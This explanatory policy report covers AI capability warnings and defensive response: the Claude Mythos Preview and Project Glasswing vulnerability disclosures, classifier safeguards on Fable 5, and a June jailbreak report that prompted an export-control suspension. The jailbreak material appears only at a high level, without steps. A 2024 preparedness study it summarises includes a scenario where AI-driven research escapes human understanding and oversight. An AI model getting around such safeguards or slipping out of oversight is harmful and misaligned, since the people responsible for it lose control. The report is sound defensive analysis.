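3. **Act if necessary.** If a threshold was crossed, the government could restrict access to the weights of some models or choose another measure, such as tighter control of materials that a weapon requires.

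The central idea was marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. One indicator was therefore how well open models performed at specific dangerous tasks compared with those alternatives. Another was the lag between closed and open models. The shorter the lag, the less time government officials have to study a capability in closed models and decide what to do before it becomes freely available.

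The plan suits open weights well because it does not depend on reports from developers. But its final step can come too late, because a restriction adopted after a dangerous model is released applies only to later models. The thresholds would therefore have to be based on what closed models can do and leave a margin for the lag.

The government has carried out parts of the plan without adopting it as a whole. After President Trump rescinded the executive order, his administration promoted American open-weight models, while CAISI continued to test open models from China. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. It later found that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest cyber ability of any open-weight model at its release, though it was still well behind the strongest closed American models. Together with the joint report on K3, these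 tests supply much of the evidence that NTIA wanted on cyberattacks. UK AISI and Epoch AI publish figures on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

No American agency has published thresholds for this evidence, so even a very bad result would not oblige anyone to respond. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open-source models.

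## From warning to response

A warning about a dangerous capability is useful only if defenders can act on it before attackers gain the capability too. How much time defenders have depends on how quickly others catch up and how long the warning takes to reach the people who can act on it.

### Calculating the useful lead time

The clock starts on the day a developer's model first has the capability. From then on:

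useful lead time = time until others have the capability − delays in detection, reporting and triage

Suppose other developers will catch up in 180 days. The first developer takes 20 days to notice what its model can do and 10 days to report it, and officials take 15 days to check the report and pass it on. These delays add up to 45 days, so defenders have 135 days left. If they need 200 days to repair the systems at risk, they will be 65 days short.

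Even if faster reporting eliminated all three delays, defenders would have 180 days, 20 fewer than they need. To close the gap, they would also have to work faster, or someone would have to slow the spread of the capability, for example by protecting the model's weights from theft.

If repairs progress steadily, defenders who are 65 days short will still have finished about two-thirds of the work when attackers catch up, and can repair the most important systems first.

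The time until others catch up is the hardest number to estimate. It falls to almost nothing if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

### What each party can do

| Who | Within days | Within months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Restrict access, guard the weights more closely, block dangerous requests | Help defenders use the model, build better safeguards, delay a wider release |
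| Government | Test the claim, brief operators of critical systems, restrict access by law | Pay for repairs, change regulations, negotiate with other states |
| Computing providers | Patch their own systems, cut off customers they catch attacking others | Check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power |
| Software makers and operators | Install existing patches, disconnect exposed machines | Fix newly found flaws, replace old systems |
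| DNA synthesis firms | Send more suspicious orders to a human reviewer | Update their screening software |

Most of the quick measures are easy to reverse, so they are suitable while the evidence is still limited. They mainly allow time for the slower measures to take effect. A developer can restrict its own model in an afternoon, but this does not restrict a rival's model that appears six months later.

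### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the best real test of these ideas. In February, Anthropic began using an early version to look for flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). On 7 April it announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected defenders access. Some of the news had already leaked in a draft blog post, through a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

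Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they had more lead time than the public.

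Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were both real and serious.

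Repairs were much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the May figures for open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6 percent) | 629 (12 percent) |
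| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while about 21 more were reported each day. At that rate of patching, the November backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear.

The true position is probably somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and they may reasonably leave minor ones unfixed. The November figures also cover flaws found by every Claude model, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company had just removed many duplicates from the total. However, a patch protects only the users who install it.

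A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is not especially slow, but the number of flaws made the work difficult. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product based on a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

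Anthropic was also a bottleneck. In November it had nearly 38,000 possible flaws on its list and had reported only about 13 percent of them, because people had to check most of the findings first. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases are few, but they show that other people, possibly including attackers, can find the same flaws independently.

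### How much warning there was

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview itself, so governments did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims about the model. The institute's write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up from earlier models.

Epoch AI based its estimate that the model was seven months ahead of the trend on an index combining about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw. The 90 percent confidence interval was three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and tests that were already too easy.

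The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of how serious a flaw was.

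If older models could already find most of the flaws, attackers may have had that ability before April, and the warning gave almost no useful lead time for it. The new danger was that a model could turn the flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI's central estimate put the model seven months ahead of the trend in early April, which suggests that the trend would reach that ability around early November. Defenders who first heard of it on 7 April therefore had about 214 days to prepare. By 2 November, 209 of those days had passed, and maintainers were known to have patched 12 percent of the open-source flaws reported to them.

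The date is uncertain, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. At the current rate of repair, much of the backlog would remain even at the latest of these dates. An earlier announcement would have helped, but the slow repairs were a much larger problem.

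### General release after nine weeks

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards.

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

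After this release, the lead time depended partly on the classifiers. If someone had found a universal jailbreak in June, attackers would have had the capability months before any rival developer caught up.

The timing also raises a question about Anthropic's judgement. On 2 June, the company wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later, it said they were robust enough and released the model. It may have finished its tests in between, but outsiders had to trust its own assessment of a product it wanted to sell.

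### The false alarm of June

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

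The controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the researchers' technique.

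This account comes from the company, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small. But if the comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon report revealed a weakness in the safeguards, not a new danger to the public. Officials could have made the same comparison within a few days.

The suspension also hurt defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, and the first American organisations regained it only after the government approved this on 26 June. They kept access to Anthropic's other models.

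False alarms are unavoidable if governments act before they are certain. A simple rule helps to decide when to act anyway:

act if probability that the danger is real × harm avoided > cost of acting

In an invented case, a response would avoid $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. Asking operators to check their systems costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 0.1 percent. Suspending a popular model costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10 percent. Officials with a weak report should therefore start with the cheap measures while they check the report, unless waiting a few days could be disastrous.

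Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, a promise Fortune (2026) described as an attempt to avoid further delays.

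*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues that governments more often make the opposite mistake, citing the warnings ignored before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. It proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet weekly to examine weak signals and report to one senior White House official with the authority to act.

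The historical examples are less convincing than they seem. They include only warnings that came true, since false alarms are usually forgotten, so they cannot show how often early action would have been a waste. The council is still a good idea because it would give officials a regular place to compare a new report with other evidence. Such a comparison might have prevented the June suspension, and it might also prevent a missed danger.

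### Who should decide on early access

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic found the capability, coordinated the reports and chose who could use the model. Combining these roles saved time because nobody had to negotiate a handover and the engineers who understood the model best could help the defenders directly. No government programme was ready to do this work in April.

The arrangement also gave one company a great deal of power over other people's security. Aspen Digital published a paper by four Comcast employees who want public rules on early access, similar to those for disclosing software flaws. They warn that a developer left to choose who gets early access may overlook critical industries it does not know well, give its chosen partners an advantage over their competitors, or release capabilities faster than defenders can cope.

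Anthropic's statements support the first point. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it said that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented among the first partners. Comcast, as a communications company, has an interest in the matter, but hospitals and water utilities could make the same complaint.

The proposed rules would state who is eligible for access, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms. Eligibility would depend on how much damage an organisation's failure would cause. Existing bodies could run the system without a new licensing regime.

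Public rules could slow the first days of a response, when speed matters most. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing on the rules and a list of eligible organisations before the next warning. Publishing the list would show attackers which organisations lack access, so it would be wiser to publish the criteria and keep the names confidential.

Letting a government decide would not remove the risk of arbitrary choices, as the June suspension showed. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do such work. In October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This makes the process more open, but the company still decides who qualifies.

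### Why biology is harder

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) warns that a similar shock could come in biology, with much less preparation. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials have had years of practice in sharing information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and government and AI companies have no established channels for this kind of threat. Hersman, who previously led the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, calls the June response a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

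Much of the relevant intelligence is secret. A company may see a user ask strange questions about a virus without knowing that officials are watching the user's group, while the officials may not know about the questions. Under export control law, a company that passes on weapons-related findings could also face penalties, so it may find it safer to say nothing.

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where company staff and officials with security clearances would share information about AI threats, starting with biology. Companies would provide suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and test results, but not logs that identify ordinary users. Regulators and police could not use the data to punish the companies. The main practical difficulty is that clearances are slow and limited to American citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. The centre would probably depend on a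 small core of cleared experts.

Defence also usually takes longer in biology than in software. A software company can patch a serious flaw in weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, a record. If defenders had 135 days, as in the worked example, a vaccine on that schedule would come about 200 days too late. DNA suppliers could update their screening much sooner, but this would not stop someone who can make DNA without them.

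Restricting access therefore matters more in biology, where there are fewer other safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to the weaker model. One reason was a test in which its newest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, despite not being trained for the task. The test used a virus that delivers gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

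### The preparedness study of 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked how well the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They worked through three invented scenarios:

- **Loss of control.** A company uses AI to automate its own research, and progress speeds up until nobody understands the experiments. Worried employees do not know whom in government to call.
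- **Theft.** A developer pauses work on a powerful model to build safeguards, but a foreign state steals the weights with an insider's help.
- **Biological weapons.** A company publishes a model's weights after its safeguards pass safety tests. Within months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

The study found weaknesses at each stage of a response. In the first and third scenarios, company employees would notice the danger first, and the government might hear late or not at all. At the time, developers had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a worrying ability that an engineer happened to notice. A junior official who heard might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI that does research is a security threat. Once the weights were out, the government would have few options.

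The authors made ten recommendations, and the government has acted on some of them since.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors inside AI companies | In the draft SAFE AI Act, which is not law |
| An office for AI emergencies | The Super Intelligence Force does part of this work |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Clearer for cyberattack since the June order, but not for biology |
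| Plans and regular drills | Hersman was still calling for joint exercises in July |
| International coordination | Joint British and American tests, interrupted by September's dispute over access |

The federal reporting duty that the study relied on no longer exists, so detection in Washington now depends more on voluntary agreements. The study raised the concern that officials would be too slow or confused to respond, but in June 2026 the government took a leading model off the market within three days of its launch. It did so without a reliable way to check the evidence first.

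The scenarios show where a response could break down, but not how likely any of the emergencies is. Wasil and colleagues say they chose the scenarios for plausibility. The study is therefore useful for planning but a poor basis for deciding how much money to spend.

### Prediction or general resilience

Some critics would rather fund general resilience than monitoring. Forecasts are often wrong, warnings may come late, and defenders may be unable to act on them in time. Measures that work against many kinds of attack don't depend on forecasts. In computer security, they include secure default settings, a second login step besides the password, detailed logs and good backups. In biology, they include better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases.

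The Glasswing figures strongly support this view. Even with a warning, money and a powerful tool, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the reported open-source flaws after seven months. Anthropic itself recommends basic security controls because they help "without depending on any single patch landing in time".

Resilience also reduces the lead time defenders need. In the worked example, defenders needed 200 days and had 135. If they had already done 65 days of that work before the warning, they would have finished on time.

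But general measures cannot replace every specific one. A second login step does not fix a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login page, and a DNA supplier cannot screen for a new kind of dangerous design until someone describes it. An early warning can also make a developer hold back a model, which a hospital's preparations cannot do. Organisations also tend to postpone general improvements. Anthropic admits that its security advice is not new, but a credible estimate of when attackers will have better tools may persuade managers who have ignored that advice for years.

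The two approaches hardly compete for money. The coordinating office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed in 2024 would cost $8 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic offered in free use of a single model. Most of the money should go to resilience, because repairs and equipment are expensive and useful whichever threat comes first. A small warning system can help decide which hospitals, programs and laboratories to protect first.
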